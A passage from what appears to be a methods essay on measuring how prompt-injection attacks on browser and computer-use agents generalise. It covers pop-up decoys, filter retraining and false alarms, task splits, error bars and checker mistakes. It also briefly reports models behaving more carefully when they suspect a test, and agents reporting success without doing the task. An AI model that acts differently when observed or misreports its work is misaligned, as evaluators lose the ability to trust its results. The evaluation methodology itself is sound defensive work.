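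Optimisation made a much larger difference to SnapGuard, another filter in the benchmark. On the fixed pages, SnapGuard cut completed attacks to 15.9% for browser agents and 24.3% for computer agents, but nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, and many test pages happened to be plain. After optimisation, the rates were 80.6% and 78.3%. A filter can do well on unfamiliar attacks because of an incidental feature of the test pages, which readers cannot tell from a single success rate.

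### What retraining cost

The researchers then fine-tuned the larger version of WARD on their attack pages. They measured false alarms on harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench and on harmless versions of their own pop-ups, which had a legitimate notice and no malicious destination.

| Measure | Type of agent | WARD, 2B | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks completed | Browser | 87.0% | 0.0% |
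| Attacks completed | Computer | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| False alarms, harmless versions of the new pop-ups | Browser | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| False alarms, harmless versions of the new pop-ups | Computer | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| False alarms, harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups | Browser | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| False alarms, harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups | Computer | 0.0% | 45.6% |

The retrained filter stopped every attack, but it seems largely to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Its false-alarm rate was 76.7%. If a browser agent met 1,000 pop-ups, 10 of them malicious, the filter would stop it at about 760 harmless ones to catch those 10, and most users would switch the filter off.

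The zeros may also be scores on known cases. The researchers report no test on attack pages kept out of the retraining, and the starting rates of 87.0% and 91.5% are those of the fixed pages. It is unknown whether the retrained filter would stop a pop-up outside the original six, or the same six on a website outside the original ten.

Part of the difficulty lies in the filter's input. When WARD prepares a page, it keeps the text and the tag names but probably discards the address behind a button. If so, a real sign-in notice and a fake one with the same wording would produce identical input, and training could not teach the filter to distinguish them.

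Where the wording does differ, better training examples might help. *BrowseSafe++* pairs each attacked page with a clean copy and trains its detectors to score the attacked one higher. Its text detector wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40% of clean test pages, depending on the format. For the pop-ups here, the clean copy would need a harmless pop-up in the same place, or the filter could again learn that any pop-up means an attack.

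## How to build and read a split between known and unknown tasks

Most of the published tests leave out at least one figure needed to calculate a generalisation gap, usually the success rate on the design tasks. Adding it costs little if the researchers plan the split before they design the attack. The steps are:

1. State whose knowledge the split concerns: the attacker's, the agent's or a filter's.
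2. Divide the tasks before designing anything, by app or site if the claim is about new apps, and otherwise by goal.
3. Design the attack on one side only, then freeze it.
4. Run the frozen attack on both sides with the same agent settings, number of attempts, step limit and scoring rule.
5. On the same tasks, run an attack that nobody optimised, and run the agent with no attack at all.
6. Report every rate, with the number of apps and tasks behind it.

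### What to hold out

The right split depends on the claim. To show that a decoy works on new requests in a calendar app, researchers only need to hold out requests. To show that an attack works in new apps, they have to hold out whole apps, so that each app's tasks are either all known or all unknown. Holding out random tasks from familiar apps supports only the first claim.

In a test of a defence, the attacks themselves can be known or unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The researchers who retrained WARD could similarly have held out one of their six pop-ups.

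A report that calls tasks "unseen" also needs to say whether the agent or the attacker has not seen them. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), the browser test uses 129 environments that were "never seen during training", so they are unknown to the agent, but the attackers knew them and wrote attacks for them. In a coding test in the same document, the attacking program trained on 40 scenarios and then attacked the model on those same 40. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model, because real attackers rarely know the exact scenario. Neither test measures how well an attack works on tasks that the attacker did not foresee.

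### Leakage between the sides

Splitting individual instructions at random lets the attacker see many of the test goals in other wordings. Suppose each goal appears in three wordings, and the attacker designs on a random 40% of the instructions. For each held-out wording, there is a 64% chance that the design tasks include at least one of the other two. If the attack succeeds on 80% of goals the attacker has seen and 50% of the rest, its success rate on the "unknown" tasks will be about 69%, and the measured gap will be 11 points instead of the true 30.

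All rewordings of a goal therefore belong on the same side of the split, as do all tasks that a benchmark generates from one template by changing a name or a date. If a benchmark pairs each user request with several attacker goals, all pairs with the same request should also stay on one side. When researchers divide the pairs at random, as in AgentVigil, nearly every request ends up on both sides.

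If researchers look at the held-out results, improve the attack and test it again on the same tasks, those tasks have become design tasks. The same leak happens automatically when an attacker keeps learning during the test, as in *Genesis*.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, warn that a web-enabled agent may look up a benchmark's instructions or answers during a run, and that developers may reuse evaluation logs in training. In a test of attacks, the agent could therefore be familiar with a well-known benchmark but not with newly written held-out tasks. Researchers who run the test sites on their own machines can block outside lookups, but they cannot undo earlier training.

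### Running both sides alike

After freezing the attack, the researchers should run it afresh on the design tasks and not rely on its score from the search. That score is partly luck, as in the earlier example where the best of 20 equally good wordings scored 69% with a true rate of 40%. The search score minus the fresh score shows how much luck came from the agent's randomness. The fresh score minus the held-out rate shows the effect of changing the tasks. (An agent that behaves the same way every time will repeat its lucky results, so the second figure will include them.)

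A difference in the number of attempts can by itself create a gap between design tasks and held-out tasks. VentureBeat reported, from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A study that made 200 attempts on each design task and one on each held-out task could therefore find a gap of 61 points even if the tasks were identical. No simple formula corrects for this, because some cases must be much harder to attack than others. If each attempt had independently succeeded 17.8% of the time, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%.

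Step limits work the same way. If an agent has a 10% chance of clicking a decoy at each step, it clicks within five steps 41% of the time and within fifteen steps 79%. A limit that grows with task length would make an attack look stronger on whichever side of the split has longer tasks.

Even careful testers can get the settings wrong. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 in graphical interfaces succeeded in 0.54% of attempts with extended thinking and 0.39% without it. Gray Swan, the security company whose attacking program Anthropic used, later found that the runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default had changed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) gives the corrected rates as 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without it. These rates suggest that thinking makes a large difference, though it had appeared to make none in the original results.

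Some products also change models during a task. Fable 5.1's safety classifiers route certain requests about cybersecurity or biology to older Claude models. In Anthropic's browser test, this happened in about 16% of attempts, and those attempts included 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The success rate was about 12% after a switch and under 1% otherwise. Researchers should record which model answered, because an attack will seem to generalise unusually well if held-out tasks trigger the switch more often than design tasks.

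### Harder tasks or a weaker attack

A lower success rate on held-out tasks may only mean that those tasks are harder to attack. The usual check is an attack that nobody optimised on either side, such as a generic text written before the split. Write $A$ for the success rate of the attack under test and $C$ for that of the control, with subscripts for design and held-out tasks:

$$\text{adjusted gap} = (A_{\text{design}} - A_{\text{held-out}}) - (C_{\text{design}} - C_{\text{held-out}})$$

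If the attack falls from 80% to 65% and the control falls from 40% to 30%, the original 15-point gap shrinks to 5 points after adjustment.

On a benchmark of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. The September edition is probably harder for the models, so the increase does not necessarily mean that Opus 5 became weaker. That edition had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also rose, from 20.0% in Anthropic's July figures to 27.0% in OpenAI's on a nearly identical newer edition. The comparison is rough because the September tests of Opus 5 also allowed switches to an older model.

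The result depends on measuring both falls in percentage points. In the example, the attack kept 81% of its success (65 of 80 points), while the control kept only 75% (30 of 40). The attack therefore lost a smaller share of its success than the control, even though the adjusted gap shows that it lost more points. Neither scale is always right. The choice matters less when the control's success rate is close to the attack's. A control that succeeds 2% of the time is nearly useless because its rate can fall by at most 2 points.

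If the attack comes from an automatic search, researchers can avoid the problem by running the search twice. They design one attack on task set 1 and another on task set 2, then test both attacks on both sets. Each set is then known for one attack and unknown for the other. Suppose the first attack scores 80% on set 1 and 65% on set 2, while the second scores 70% on set 2 and 75% on set 1. The gaps between known and unknown tasks are 15 points and −5 points. Averaging them cancels out the difference in difficulty between the sets and gives a gap of 5 points. This method requires a second search, and each search can use only half the tasks.

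Runs with no attack show how often the agent takes the action the attacker wants by accident or because the request was ambiguous. If that happens in 5% of runs on design tasks and 20% of runs on held-out tasks, part of the attack's apparent success on held-out tasks would have occurred without the attack.

### How wide the interval is

Suppose an attack succeeds on 32 of 40 known tasks and 26 of 40 unknown ones. The rates are 80% and 65%, so the gap is 15 points. If the 80 results are independent, its standard error is

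$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{40} + \frac{0.65\times 0.35}{40}} = 0.098$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 19 points, on either side of the estimate, from about −4 to 34 points. The attack may lose anywhere from nothing to more than a third of its success rate on new tasks.

Tasks from one app are rarely independent, since a decoy that is easy to overlook in a calendar will be easy to overlook on most calendar tasks. Suppose each side has 40 tasks from 5 apps, different apps on each side, and the correlation between results in the same app is 0.3. With $m$ tasks per app and correlation $\rho$, the variance is multiplied by

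$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 7 \times 0.3 = 3.1$$

The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 3.1, about 1.76. The interval then extends 34 points either way, from −19 to 49. This is still slightly too narrow, because the multiplier 1.96 is accurate only with many apps. With ten apps in total, a $t$ distribution with 8 degrees of freedom gives 40 points either way.

In a real study the correlation is unknown, but the data can supply it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the method for tests of language models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) restates the formula, which amounts to

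$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks on one side of the split, and $D_c$ is the number of successes in app $c$ minus the number expected if that app had the overall success rate. If tasks in the same app tend to succeed or fail together, these differences are large and the standard error grows. Researchers calculate the standard error for each side, then combine the two by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. They can also resample the data many times, drawing whole apps instead of single tasks, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. Repeated runs of one task need similar treatment, because three runs on each of 40 tasks are not 120 independent results.

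Ignoring the apps in this example makes the standard error 43% too small, and underestimates of that size seem common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

Extra tasks in the same apps narrow the interval very little. Doubling the tasks to 80 per side in the same 5 apps narrows it from 34 points either way to 32. Doubling the apps instead, with eight tasks in each, narrows it to 24.

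If the claim is about new tasks in the same apps, each app can appear on both sides of the split. An app that is easy to attack then raises both rates, so its effect mostly cancels in the difference. With the same 5 apps on both sides and the same correlation, the interval extends only about 16 points either way, provided that each app is equally easy to attack on both sides. A split by app puts different apps on each side, so their effects don't cancel. It would need about 53 apps per side, with eight tasks in each app, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points, but AndroidWorld has only 20 apps in total.

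Adjusting for a control widens the interval again. In the earlier example, with 40 independent tasks per side, the adjusted gap is 5 points, plus or minus 28. Since both attacks run on the same tasks, researchers can subtract one result from the other on each task before averaging. If the two results have a correlation of 0.3, this narrows the interval to plus or minus 24 points.

To show that an attack generalises, researchers should choose a margin before the test, perhaps 10 points, and check that the whole interval falls inside it. An interval that only includes zero is not enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses margins fixed in advance in this way to test whether a model has changed. None of the intervals above comes close to fitting inside such a margin.

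### Floors and ceilings

A generalisation gap can only appear if the attack succeeds reasonably often on the design tasks, and against recent frontier models it often doesn't. The table gives results from Anthropic's two system cards, all with extended thinking. The attacker had 10 attempts per scenario in the browser tests and 200 in the others. "Probes" are filters that scan what the agent reads for injected instructions, and "auto mode" adds a second filter that can block dangerous actions.

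| Model and test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, browser, no safeguards (July) | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Opus 5, browser, auto mode (July) | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Fable 5.1, browser, no probes (September) | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Fable 5.1, browser, auto mode (September) | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Fable 5.1, computer use, no probes (September) | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
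| Opus 5, coding, older attacker, no probes (September) | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker, no probes (September) | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker, probes (September) | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

If attacks succeed in none of 129 independent cases, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, because at that rate all 129 would fail 5% of the time. For 110 cases the limit is 2.7%. These limits apply to the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so the comparable figure for Opus 5 without safeguards is 8.5% (11 of 129), not 3.7%.

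Attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If they were independent, a 3.7% success rate per attempt would have produced successes in about 40 scenarios instead of 11. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would therefore put the limit too low, at 0.23%.

If an attack fails on every known and unknown task, the gap between the two success rates is zero, as it would be for a page with no attack on it. The coding results in the table show how little we may learn about the model from a low success rate. When Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. The older attacker would have produced almost no successes to compare between known and unknown tasks.

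The last two rows show a ceiling. The probes cut successful attempts by four fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. With 200 attempts, counting the scenarios in which the attack succeeded hides this drop, and it would hide a difference between tasks just as easily. Researchers who reach a ceiling can count successful attempts instead. If they reach a floor, where attacks almost never succeed, they can use a stronger attack or measure an earlier stage, such as whether the content diverted the agent.

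Other developers face the same problem. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which is not yet saturated, attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, and suspects one more often on old benchmark tasks than on newly written ones, attacks will succeed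 more often on the new tasks for that reason alone. Writing both sets of tasks at the same time and in the same style would reduce this effect.

### Wrong verdicts

All these calculations assume that the scoring is correct. Dong and colleagues checked 150 runs that five benchmarks for web and desktop agents had marked as failures. Two AI models judged every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all the runs the models disagreed on.

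They found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with an interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases, the agent had done the task but the checking program rejected the result. In the other 7, the task was impossible; one was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The share of wrong verdicts ranged from 0 of 24 on WorkArena, a benchmark of office workflows, to 5 of 23 on each of two other benchmarks.

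The audit covered only failures, so it could not detect runs that a benchmark had wrongly passed, which also occur. *Veritas* (2026) examined the checking programs for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and found that 27 of them accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Across the benchmarks in that part of the *Veritas* audit, checking programs were more often too lenient than too strict.

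Both audits concern whether the agent completed the user's task. An attack test asks whether it did what the attacker wanted, so its error rate may be quite different, but the same kinds of error can occur. If a checker misses a share $u$ of true successes and wrongly counts a share $v$ of failures, a true rate $p$ appears as

$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-u)\,p + v\,(1-p)$$

If $u$ and $v$ are the same for known and unknown tasks, the errors shrink the measured gap. With $u$ at 20% and $v$ at zero, a true gap of 15 points appears as 12. Errors that differ between known and unknown tasks are worse, because they can create a gap where there is none. Suppose the attack succeeds 60% of the time on all tasks, but the checker misses 5% of successes on known tasks and 20% on unknown ones. It misses more on unknown tasks because the agent more often reaches the attacker's goal there in a way nobody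 anticipated. The observed rates are then 57% and 48%, and the 9-point gap comes entirely from the checker's errors.

Such differences are plausible, since researchers usually debug a checker on the tasks they know best. The remedy is to have people read a random sample of successes and failures from each set, without knowing which set a run came from. Researchers should remove impossible tasks from both sets before the test, unless they included them on purpose.

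### Requests the app cannot fulfil

Unsupported tasks are deliberately impossible, and a checker written for ordinary tasks will misjudge them. It tests for a final state that the agent cannot produce, so every run fails and a sensible agent scores the same as a reckless one. The researchers therefore have to decide in advance what counts as a good response.

| What the agent does | Supported request | Unsupported request |
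|---|---|---|
| Stops and explains that the app can't do it | Error | Correct |
| Opens another app that can do it | Correct if the user's instructions allow it | Correct if the user's instructions allow it |
| Reports success without having done it | Error | Error |
| Tries things until the step limit | Error | Error |
| Clicks the decoy | Misled | Misled |

In a simple test of this sort, OpenAI gives a model a task that normally needs a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts a failure if the model does not admit the limitation in its final message. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A similar rule would work for a note-taking app that receives a request to send money.

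The definition of a misleading action may also need to change. Liu and colleagues counted two actions as misled, and one was ending the task early. Ending early is correct on an unsupported request, so the same rule would record good behaviour as a successful attack. If the planted message is that the task is impossible, researchers cannot tell from the final action whether the agent believed the message or worked it out from the app.

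Finally, someone has to check that the tasks labeled unsupported are in fact unsupported. For example, a note-taking app with a "share" button may be able to pass a note to the phone's messaging app, so an agent could legitimately carry out a request to send a text message.
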